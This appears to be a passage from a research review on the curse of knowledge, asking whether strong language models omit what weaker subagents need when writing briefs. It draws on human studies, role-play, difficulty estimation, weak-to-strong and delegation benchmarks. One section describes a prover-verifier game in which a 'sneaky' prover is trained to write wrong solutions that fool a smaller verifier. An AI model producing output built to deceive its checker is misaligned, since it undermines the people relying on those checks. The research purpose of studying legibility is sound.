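Leaving things unsaid is often sensible, because removing every ambiguity would waste a great deal of a speaker's time. Martin and colleagues (1987) reported that their language-processing system found 455 possible grammatical structures for one fairly simple request to list some sales. People understand such sentences easily because context rules out nearly all the readings.

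An expert can also knowingly give a listener too little information to save effort. Experts' ratings of how well they communicated help to identify such cases. An intern who cut a hand-off short to get home would presumably know that it was poor, but Chang and colleagues' interns thought theirs were good. Newton's tappers expected listeners to recognize half of their songs, so they weren't deliberately giving them too little information.

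Explicit warnings also failed to reduce people's tendency to project their own knowledge onto others (Pohl and Hell, 1996). This suggests that carelessness is not the main cause, since a warning should have led at least some people to take more care.

However, these results come mostly from judgments that take a few seconds, whereas writing complete instructions can take hours. Saving effort could therefore explain many omissions in workplaces, even though it explains little of the bias in the laboratory.

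### Speakers who adapt to their listeners

People give much better instructions when they can tell how well the listener is following. Isaacs and Clark (1987) had pairs of people arrange pictures of New York landmarks, with one partner directing the other. Some participants knew the city well and others didn't. Partners quickly worked out how much each other knew and adjusted. Someone who knew the city could use a landmark's name with a partner who also knew it, but describe the building to one who didn't.

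Feedback probably has to be specific to improve instructions. In Camerer and colleagues' experiment, where feedback failed, students received one number after each company, and the next company had a different report and different earnings. Knowing that they had overestimated the first group once didn't tell them which details of the next report the group would overlook. In conversation, a listener can ask about the exact word that confused them, and the speaker can clarify it at once. Feedback from the reader can improve prompts for models too, but a subagent that can't ask questions gives its orchestrator no such feedback before the work begins.

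Records of past mistakes can partly replace a live listener. PBS's *The science of smart four secrets to lift the curse of expertise* cites Ken Koedinger, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who points out that online courses now record which parts students find hard. Instructors who consult these records no longer have to imagine the difficulties. The article also advises experts to recall their own time as beginners, but this is less reliable because hindsight bias tends to make them misremember how much they once knew.

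The bias may also be smaller than early experiments suggested, at least in simple situations. Birch and Bloom (2007) told students a story in which Denise moves her sister Vicki's violin while Vicki is away. Students who knew the violin's new location were more likely to think that Vicki would look there first, especially if Denise had put it somewhere plausible. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the test in seven experiments with large samples. They couldn't reliably reproduce the result and estimated that the true effect was less than half the size of the original.

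The failed replication doesn't directly undermine the work on experts' predictions or instructions. The violin story makes it obvious what Vicki hasn't seen, which may be why adults make few mistakes, whereas a real expert has to work out what the listener doesn't know. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about precise effect sizes from older studies, some of which had fewer than 20 people in a group.

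### When full guidance harms able learners

Explaining everything, a simple remedy for experts who tend to explain too little, can hinder learners who already know a lot. Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller reviewed this pattern, known as the expertise reversal effect, in 2003. Novices learn more from studying worked examples, which show every step, than from solving problems themselves. As learners gain knowledge, solving problems becomes more effective.

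The same reversal occurs when a diagram and a text explain the same thing. Novices do best with the two combined, which saves them from having to match the text to the diagram, while more knowledgeable learners do better with only one.

The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. Novices need guidance because they have no organised knowledge to rely on. Learners who have that knowledge must compare the guidance with it, which takes effort and adds nothing. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Many studies measure mental load by asking learners to rate how hard a task was. Some researchers also think that redundant guidance mainly reduces motivation.

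The effect suggests that an expert can explain too much as well as too little. An instructor who corrects for the curse of knowledge by spelling out every step for everyone will help novices but may hold back more advanced students. Tutoring software has had some success removing steps from worked examples as each student improves, which works better than removing them on a fixed schedule.

These studies measure what people learn, whereas a brief only has to get one task done. A capable programmer might find an overlong brief tedious but still carry it out correctly. The strong reader in the two-probability model is a closer parallel, since one extra stated requirement could easily hurt its performance.

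### Which causes could affect a language model

The human experiments let us ask, for each cause of the bias, whether a language model could have something similar, but they can't show that models have the same bias.

Misjudging the listener is the easiest to imagine in a model, because it requires only a biased prediction. A strong model estimating what a small model will do is like Camerer and colleagues' informed students, and the same w can measure how far its own knowledge distorts the estimate. In the earlier example, the strong model left argument names unchanged in 99 of 100 attempts and the small model in 40. A writer with a w of 0.5 would expect the small model to succeed about 70 times, midway between the two. If it stated only the rules it expected the reader to break at least a third of the time, it would omit the rule about argument names.

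There is reason to expect some bias of this kind in models, because everything in a model's context can influence what it writes, and it has no ordinary way to set a fact aside while predicting what a reader without that fact would do. But models also train on huge numbers of beginners' questions, tutorials and corrected mistakes, which could reduce this bias. This material is much like the evidence about learners that Koedinger recommends, and no human expert has read as much of it. Direct tests of models' predictions about weaker readers are needed to show which influence is stronger.

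A model could make the same error as people under the illusion of transparency without having an inner experience, such as hearing a melody while tapping. When the orchestrator writes "the API", the conversation and the open files make it obvious which interface it means. If it rereads the brief with that material still in its context, the phrase will probably look clear, but the subagent gets the phrase without that material.

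Models may plausibly also have a counterpart to experts' automated skill. A model's abilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which it can't inspect and translate into instructions. For example, it may leave argument names unchanged without ever stating that rule. The parallel is imperfect, because the expert once followed the steps consciously and the model may never have done so. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which puts at least some of the steps into words. The steps most likely to be missing from their instructions would be those they take without mentioning them in their reasoning.

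Of the four causes, saving effort differs most between humans and models, since a model doesn't get tired. But training can reward short answers, and a developer can tell a model to save tokens. Either could lead a model to write too short a brief even if it knows what information its reader lacks. Saving effort alone could explain why GPT-6.1-Sol writes shorter briefs than Claude Opus 5.5.

Models also have an advantage over human experts in checking their instructions. A tapper can't forget the song to hear how the taps sound without it, but a harness can give a model's brief to a fresh instance of the same model, which hasn't seen the conversation or the files. That instance's questions could reveal information missing from the brief, but not the extra guidance a weaker model would need because it is less capable.

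## Whether models can judge what a weaker reader lacks

Premise 3 is that a writer omits things because it misjudges its reader. To get the brief right, the writer has to track what the reader has seen, such as whether the subagent has opened the file that mentions UTC, and predict what the reader will get wrong, such as renaming an argument. It then has to use both estimates when it writes. Current models mostly track well and predict poorly, and whether they use what they know varies with the model and the wording of the prompt.

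### Characters who repeat what they couldn't hear

Role-playing games test whether a model can both track what a character knows and use that knowledge correctly. A model playing a character often receives a record of the whole scene, including events the character can't perceive. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models keep such information out of the character's replies. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. If a companion then asks about the conversation, the character should say they didn't understand it. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B had the character mention both the mirror and the warehouse.

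A model could also name the right place by luck, so Zhang gave each of the 480 scenes a twin with a different object and place. Net use is the share of replies that name part of the scene's own hidden fact, minus the share that name part of the twin's. It is 100 percentage points if every reply uses the hidden fact and about zero if the model only guesses.

Across 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters, net use averaged 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for English speech marked as inaudible. In separate calls, Zhang asked the same models whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the unknown languages, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where the models got this right, net use was still 68.4 points. In one reply, the character complained of not understanding a word and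 then mentioned an envelope and a parking lot.

Most leading proprietary models did far better. The table gives net use, in percentage points, when the companion asked what had been said.

| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
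| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (large, open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Average of the 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 |

Size alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro always correctly identified what the character could perceive, yet it used the hidden speech about as often as models far smaller than it. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use of speech in unknown languages rose from 13.9 points in the smallest model to 82.7 in one about ten times larger, possibly because the smallest understood less of the speech. Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points when it reasoned at length before replying.

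Good behaviour could also depend on incidental features of the prompt. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's score on unheard speech from 0 to 62 points. Combining four such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 and Sonnet from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

Worked examples in the prompt cut net use by 40.4 points in the four models Zhang tried them on. This is a large improvement but probably not a complete fix, because most open-weight models started so high. Telling the model to list what the character could perceive and understand, and then to answer from the list, reduced net use by 64.7% on average. This worked well for models that wrote accurate lists, but some models included the hidden facts. Removing what the character couldn't perceive from the model's input worked dependably and brought net use to zero.

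### Why knowing and using come apart

Asking whether the character understood the speech prompts the model to consider the character's limits. If the question is instead about what was said, it directs the model to the speech, which is in the model's context, and the model has to consider the character's limits unprompted.

Zhang suggests that fiction has taught models to ignore the limits of what a character knows. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters fail to notice, so continuing a scene from an all-seeing position is familiar to a model. Consistent with this, models used the hidden facts only about 6 points less often when they wrote the character's line as the scene's author than when they role-played the character. This doesn't show that the habit comes from fiction. Too little time to think is a less likely explanation for most open-weight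 models, since letting seven of them reason first barely changed net use for unknown languages.

The equivalent mistake in a brief would look different, because a character should withhold the hidden fact and an orchestrator should pass it on. A model that treats its whole context as shared knowledge might leave UTC out of a brief, or it might mention UTC without noticing that the subagent has never heard of it, which would do no harm. Zhang's figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often briefs omit facts. They do show that a model can correctly answer that its subagent hasn't seen a file and still write as if it had.

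None of the models in the study wrote instructions, so it is unclear how often this happens in delegation. The low scores of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are encouraging because they are the kind of model that orchestrates. The scores suggest that any omissions in these models' instructions come more from misjudging what the reader can do than from losing track of who has seen what.

### Predicting what students find hard

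Most evidence on predicting a weaker party's failures concerns students, because exam boards keep records of which questions students get wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models' difficulty ratings for medical, English and college-entrance exam questions with the questions' real difficulty. The models saw the correct answers, so they didn't have to solve the questions. The average rank correlation between the ratings and real difficulty was 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and the advanced models' ratings clustered at the easy end.

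Stronger models did not consistently score higher or lower. Llama-2-7B, one of the weakest models, scored 0.04 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.44, so some ability helps. But GPT-5, a stronger problem solver than GPT-4.1, scored only 0.34.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found a similar decline with newer models. GPT-5.4 rated 92% of medium questions and 57% of hard ones as easy. At default settings, GPT-4.1's agreement with the true levels was 0.45 and GPT-5.4's was 0.20, measured by a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and larger errors count for more. GPT-5's score fell from 0.41 at minimal reasoning effort to 0.22 at high effort. This drop may be specific to GPT-5, since Qwen3-32B did better with reasoning than without in both studies.

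GPT-5 ordered the questions much better than its kappa suggests. At default settings, its rank correlation with the true levels was 0.46, close to GPT-4.1's 0.50. Its main error was that it rated nearly every question too easy. A writer with the same bias might know which step of a task is hardest for its reader and still leave that step out, because it expects the reader to manage all of them.

Both research groups attribute the problem to a curse of knowledge. Another possibility is that GPT-5 was judging for a different kind of student. When Wang and colleagues told it to play a weak student, its kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.43 on a larger set of questions. When it was told to play a good student, its kappa was 0.12, and its accuracy at each level was nearly the same as with no role. GPT-5 thus seems to judge for a good student by default. If a strong model has the same default when it delegates,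 telling it that the reader is a small model might improve the brief. However, the weak-student role had mixed effects on the other models, so this may not work for every model.

### Playing a weaker solver

A writer could instead attempt the task as the weaker model would. Models are bad at this when they are simply prompted to do it. When Li and colleagues told models to answer exam questions as low-proficiency students, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's difficulty ratings over several student roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think this only averaged out noise, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the weak-student role itself may also have helped GPT-5.

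*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated pupils with 2,359 real ones on Norwegian reading tests. The real pupils answered 68.7% of questions correctly. When told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who may make mistakes, GPT-5.4 got 97.4% right and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%. Less capable models were slightly closer to the pupils, at around 96%, but all the models scored so near 100% that the trend means little. The gap narrowed considerably when the model could extract only a limited number of statements from the text and had to answer from those alone.

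Simulation can still reveal which questions are relatively hard. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten open-weight models simulated classrooms of students at four skill levels answering 631 maths questions from a national US test. The models' direct estimates of how many students would answer correctly had almost no correlation with the real results, and GPT-4o's estimates were no better. The share of simulated students who answered correctly had a correlation of up to 0.82 with the real share when the researchers combined the best models.

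Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models weaker at maths tend to simulate students better. Gemma-2-27B, which solved 74% of the questions itself, reached a correlation of 0.78 for the oldest students, while Llama-3.3-70B solved 92% and simulated students relatively poorly. But Qwen3-4B, which solved 93%, simulated students better than Llama-3-8B, which solved 81%, so a model's family may matter as much as its ability.

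Even the good simulations were weak at predicting which type of error students would make. The most common wrong answer among simulated students matched the most common one among real students on only 31% to 47% of questions, against 20% to 25% by chance. In programming, *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simulated mistakes differ more from real ones on the problems students struggle with most. This is a serious limitation for someone writing a brief, because a writer who knows only that a small model will probably fail at the date parser can give the job to a larger one, but must foresee the renamed argument to prevent the failure through the brief.

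Simulated students also accept help too readily. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), seven models played students with particular misconceptions and received different kinds of feedback. They changed their answers at high and nearly equal rates whether or not the feedback addressed the misconception. An orchestrator that tested a brief by simulating a weaker reader might therefore approve almost any brief.

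### Predicting what another model will fail

Small models and students struggle with different questions. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90% of the models could solve 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. A strong model that judges students badly could therefore still judge small models well, because their abilities are closer to its own.

Researchers have studied this much less. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B learned from past answers to predict when each of the two would be right. When they could see the answer they were judging, Qwen predicted better, even for Llama's answers. In another setting they were about equal. The first result may only show that a stronger model is better at checking answers, whereas a model writing instructions has to anticipate errors before any answer exists.

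Models may also start from a poor estimate of their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its own success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, though Claude models did improve with capability. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), the average confidence of 20 models predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did in all but one case. A model's confidence seems to reflect how hard a question is in general, and very little about that model's particular weaknesses. A model that can judge only general difficulty would write much the same brief for every small model.

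Models sometimes underestimate their own abilities instead. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted accuracies on visual tasks 12 and 18 points below their actual ones. A model that underestimated its reader in the same way might explain too much.

A weaker model's failures are fairly predictable from records of its past answers. *Beyond Scores* (2026) used such records to build ability profiles of 41 models and predict their success on new questions. Given one question a model would get right and one it would get wrong, the profiles correctly identified which was which about 77% to 86% of the time. A model that writes instructions by intuition therefore lacks useful information that often exists.

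### Teachers that learned from a student's mistakes

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), a teacher model could send explanations to a student model on a limited share of questions about general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. The teacher saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without help, then predicted both answers for each new question and helped where it expected the largest gain. The student improved more than when the teacher chose questions by other methods. Even a weaker teacher could improve a stronger student this way, but not by helping on random questions.

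The teacher could also tailor its explanations to the student. When Saha and colleagues showed it human explanations that had corrected this student's mistakes, it wrote more helpful explanations than a teacher that had seen random human ones. Of these experiments, this is the closest to writing a brief for a weaker reader, and it supports the view that a teacher helps more when it has a better estimate of its reader. But the models were small and old by today's standards, and the teacher explained single questions and never had to pass on what it had learned from a long task, such as an hour's work in a code repository.

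Later work suggests the kind of example matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, three questions labelled with their difficulty raised GPT-5's kappa only from 0.20 to between 0.22 and 0.25, and lowered GPT-4.1's. Those labels described students in general, while Saha and colleagues' examples showed how one student responded to help. Barkan found that failing made some models less overconfident but left others unchanged, so even relevant evidence may not always help.

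Some developers now give the delegating model an estimate of what its readers lack. In *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of delegation, some orchestrators receive a list of the other models' strengths and weaknesses, in one version with their pass rates. The accompanying guidance covers when to delegate, and a pass rate doesn't show what a brief leaves out. The instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), where one model predicts another's answers, more specifically warn the predictor not to assume a correct answer "even if you think it is a simple question". A similar line could go into an orchestrator's prompt, though the researchers wrote this one for prediction, not delegation.

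### Putting experts' habits into words

A writer might judge its reader perfectly and still be unable to describe the steps the reader needs, just as human experts often can't describe skills that have become automatic. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) give some reason for optimism in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They showed GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a pupil had made a maths mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to write down the experts' decision steps. They compared its steps with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

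The researchers then recruited people with no experience of maths tutoring, gave them one of the guides or none, and had them reply to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies for usefulness and care on a ten-point scale. Without a guide, novices scored 0.84 points below experts on average. The gap was 0.43 with the experts' steps and disappeared with GPT-4o's steps. Novices with GPT-4o's steps came 0.52 points closer to the experts than those with the experts' steps. The pattern was similar when Grok 4 Fast scored the replies.

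The replies were clearly more caring, but not clearly more useful. The first of GPT-4o's steps for tutors was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one option among many. So part of the advantage may come from a simpler layout rather than deeper insight into the experts' skill.

Without the conversations, GPT-4o wrote steps from its general knowledge alone, and the novices' gap was 0.48, no better than with the experts' guide. Each conversation put a novice's reply next to an expert's, so GPT-4o had examples of what novices did differently and had less need to infer it. An orchestrator could get similar evidence from transcripts of a strong and a weak model attempting the same kind of task.

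However, GPT-4o was describing other people's skill, while a strong model writing a brief has to describe its own. The novices were also human rather than weaker models. The only weak model in the study, Claude 3 Haiku, gained nothing from the steps it drew from the conversations and did better with the human experts' guide. Haiku both wrote and followed those steps, so the problem could be in either task. Cho and colleagues don't report results for Haiku with steps written by a stronger model.

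## Weak-to-strong research and outputs that weaker models cannot follow

Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are often experiment with a weaker and a stronger model. Some study what the weaker model can teach the stronger one, while others study whether the weaker model can follow what the stronger one writes. The second question is closer to what happens when a subagent reads a brief.

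The best-known work on the first question comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on a task with correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a strong model (trained it further) on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tuned the strong model on correct labels instead, to see how well it could do. They summarised the result in one number:

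performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

For example, if the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. Recovery was much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and no method worked in every setting. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the limits mainly to the quality of the weak model and to overtraining on its labels.

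In delegation, the stronger model instructs the weaker one, which reverses Burns and colleagues' setup. Their strong model probably already had the abilities it needed, so the weak labels only had to elicit them, and it could often override the labels' errors. A weaker model given a brief has to fill in what the stronger model left out. Success in one direction therefore doesn't predict success in the other. But delegation studies can still use their method of pairing models of known unequal ability, and can adapt their measure by dividing the weaker model's improvement when it has the stronger model's text by the difference between the two models' performance working alone.

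### Solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied text that strong models write for weaker readers. They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check. They first trained a strong model on grade-school maths, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

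Kirchner and colleagues then trained the strong model, the prover, together with a small model, the verifier. Each round had the same steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions, some right and some wrong.
2. The verifier learns from them to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
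4. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to check as those from before it. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of the prover trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

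The method also depended on the verifier's size, and worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive filler. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings explain these results. If the results hold, a model that practises writing for a copy of itself won't necessarily learn to write for a weaker one.

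More recent work suggests that the tax is avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs. The models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions clearer.

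In another experiment, training a model to write for a weaker one even improved the stronger model's accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at a random point and had a 3-billion-parameter model finish it. They rewarded the larger model if the smaller one reached the right answer. After this training, the larger model scored 77.0% on a standard maths test, compared with 76.2% after ordinary training for correct answers. On an easier test, it scored 92.0% compared with 89.4%. The two models were close in ability and from the same family, so writing for a much weaker model might still reduce accuracy.

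The accuracy loss that Kirchner and colleagues found when they trained a model to write more legibly may have arisen because the same text had to serve as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. An orchestrator's brief is separate from its reasoning, so a developer could reward briefs that smaller models carry out successfully, without changing how the orchestrator reasons.

### Following a stronger model's reasoning

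Many models now write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful the traces of 12 open-weight models were to two much weaker ones, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. They gave the weak models longer and longer portions of each trace and had them finish the problem each time. A trace's score was the weak models' average accuracy over all these portions. They used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so that a model couldn't score higher just by solving more problems.

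More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and came 11th in usefulness. But the ranking doesn't support Roytburg and colleagues' general conclusion that the best-performing models rank lowest. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate models after the GPT-OSS pair, came first and third in usefulness. Across the 12 models' overall ranks, the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

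Comparing models from the same family removes some of the other differences between them. In each of the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the more accurate model wrote the less useful traces, though it ranked only one or two places lower. DeepSeek-R1 is a counterexample. It ranked third for usefulness, while a smaller, slightly less accurate model trained on its outputs ranked tenth.

Trace length predicted usefulness to the weak models better than the writer's accuracy did. Longer traces were more useful, with a correlation of 0.68, even though they repeated themselves and changed direction more often. This fits the idea that concise models skip steps a weak reader can't fill in. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, by contrast, the unintelligible solutions grew longer as they became harder to check. The human checkers there had 45 seconds to find a mistake, whereas the weak models only had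 to find something they could use.

The results in *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) look much more favourable to strong writers. Four weaker models received complete traces from three stronger ones and, on average, came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on competition maths and within 3.6 points on logic puzzles. One of the weaker models solved only 16% of the maths problems on its own.

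However, a complete trace usually contains the answer. When the readers had to answer the maths problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came after the trace had stated the result, so they were mostly copying. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of their first correct answers came before the trace stated the result.

The reader could have solved some of those problems anyway, so Cheng and colleagues looked at 494 cases where it failed without help but succeeded with the trace before the answer appeared in it. In about half, the trace supplied a general approach, such as a useful equation or a way of dividing the problem. In nearly all the others, it supplied intermediate results. A language model sorted the cases, and its labels matched the researchers' in 42 of the 50 checked. The share of cases where the trace supplied an approach is encouraging for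 delegation, because an approach is easy to include in a brief.

This kind of help is much less effective on problems far beyond the weaker model's ability. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025), ten models received the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems they had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the maths problems that were hard for all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On each model's own set of hard problems, the average success rate was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the answer. Models sometimes rejected a correct answer in the trace and pursued a wrong idea. Success rates in coding reached 47.3%, though most of the coding traces contained the answer.

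The two results are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues used problems of all difficulties, while Li and Goyal kept only those that the weaker model almost always failed. A stronger model's reasoning seems to help most with tasks just beyond what the weaker model can do alone.

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had another model remove explicit statements of the answer from each trace to keep readers from copying it. Their results on 100 medical calculations allow a comparison of two writers and two weaker readers.

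| Reader | Alone | With QwQ-32B's reasoning | With GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14% | 34% | 26% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 24% | 37% | 44% |

QwQ-32B solved 38% of the problems itself and GPT-OSS-20B solved 43%. By the adapted version of Burns and colleagues' measure, QwQ's reasoning closed 83% of the gap for the smaller reader, while GPT-OSS's closed only 41%. For the larger reader, GPT-OSS's reasoning closed the whole gap and helped more than QwQ's. Differences of seven or eight points on 100 questions could be chance, but one would expect this pattern if GPT-OSS skipped steps that a 7-billion-parameter model can fill in and a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't.

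Pal and colleagues also found that training a model for correct answers doesn't always make its reasoning less useful to other models. After such training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's own accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, and the average accuracy of five other models using its reasoning rose from 25% to 44%. When the other models used reasoning from a second model trained this way, their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

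### Teachers that are too far ahead

A small model can also learn from a strong model by being fine-tuned on its solutions, which is called distillation. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether the strongest teacher is the best, using solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared a teacher of 72 billion parameters with one of 3 billion, and separately compared long, reflective reasoning with short solutions. The table gives the average scores of some of the students on five maths tests.

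| Student's parameters | Large teacher | Small teacher | Long reasoning | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.9 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.2 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 39.7 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.5 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The smallest student learned better from the small teacher, but this advantage had disappeared by 3 billion parameters. Training on long reasoning hurt small students more, and still hurt them at 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues call this pattern the small model learnability gap. They suspect that small students lack the necessary mathematical knowledge, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths had less trouble with long reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter student did best on a mixture, scoring 45.9 when a fifth of its examples were long and the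 rest short.

Roytburg and colleagues found that longer traces helped weak readers, which counts against the idea that small models can't follow what strong models write. Their readers could use the steps in front of them, whereas Li and colleagues' students had to learn to produce such steps for new problems, which probably explains the different results. Training most changed the students' use of stylistic words such as "wait" and "but", so they may have learned the style of long reasoning more easily than the reasoning itself. A subagent has to use its brief once and doesn't have to learn to write like the orchestrator, so the experiments with readers are better evidence about delegation than those with students.

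### From solutions to briefs

Even the experiments with readers are only indirect evidence about briefs, because a reader who understands a strong model's solution may still be unable to carry out the same model's brief. A brief leaves work for the reader to do. A small model can apply a finished repair of the date parser without knowing which changes a stable API rules out, but to carry out the brief it has to work that out itself.

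Failure is more informative, because if a weak model can't finish a problem after reading most of a correct solution, a brief containing less of the work probably wouldn't help either. Li and Goyal's hardest problems seem to be of this kind.

In these experiments, the reader and writer also had the same problem statement, so the results concern only the capability gap between them. They can't show whether an orchestrator that has read about UTC will mention it in its instructions.

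They also provide little evidence about premise 3, that writers misjudge their readers. The models that wrote the reasoning traces weren't addressing a weaker reader, and most had been trained mainly to get answers right. GPT-OSS-120B's traces could be hard for a small model to use even if GPT-OSS-120B judged that model's abilities perfectly when asked. A strong model that knows it is writing for a small one might include the missing steps, so the prompts that strong models write for weaker ones are a closer test of this premise.

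An orchestrator could attach its reasoning trace to the brief. In the date example, the trace might mention UTC even if the brief doesn't, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a small model could make good use of it. But the trace would still omit any habit that the orchestrator never puts into words, such as keeping argument names unchanged. Also, the developers of most leading proprietary models release only summaries of the traces, which could leave out the steps that a weaker reader needs.

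## Context lost in briefs to subagents

Premise 1 is that briefs omit information the subagent needs, and premise 2 is that the orchestrator had that information. When the missing information is a fact, researchers can check both premises by searching what the orchestrator read, what it wrote to the subagent and what the subagent then did.

### A field name that never reached the subagent

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) made this check on 292 programs. The benchmark tests whether a model can build an AI agent for a business, such as an agent that reviews contracts. An orchestrator interviews a simulated customer, plans the work and delegates the coding to a subagent. Each call to the subagent starts a new conversation in which it sees only the text the orchestrator writes for it, although the files it has created remain. The orchestrator's instructions call for clear task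 descriptions and relevant context, but they don't require it to copy technical details word for word.

On three of the seven tasks, the finished program receives a document in a field named `file_data`. The orchestrator's system prompt always contains this name. If no brief mentions it, the subagent may write code that looks for the document under another name and finds nothing. This omission is easy to detect by searching the briefs for the name. Orchestrators can also leave out business rules and customers' answers, but a rule can be worded in many ways, so its omission is hard to measure.

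Srivastava and colleagues assigned each failure over a field name to one of three causes:

- Hand-off loss: the orchestrator had the name but put it in none of its briefs.
- Elicitation gap: the orchestrator never obtained the name, usually because it didn't ask the customer.
- Implementation error: a brief contained the name and the subagent still got it wrong.

Only a hand-off loss fits both premises. It occurred in 29 of the 292 builds (9.9%). All 29 concerned `file_data`, which matters on only three tasks, where the rate was 23%. The count is conservative because it excludes cases where the orchestrator passed on a name after the subagent had written the code, which counted as implementation errors.

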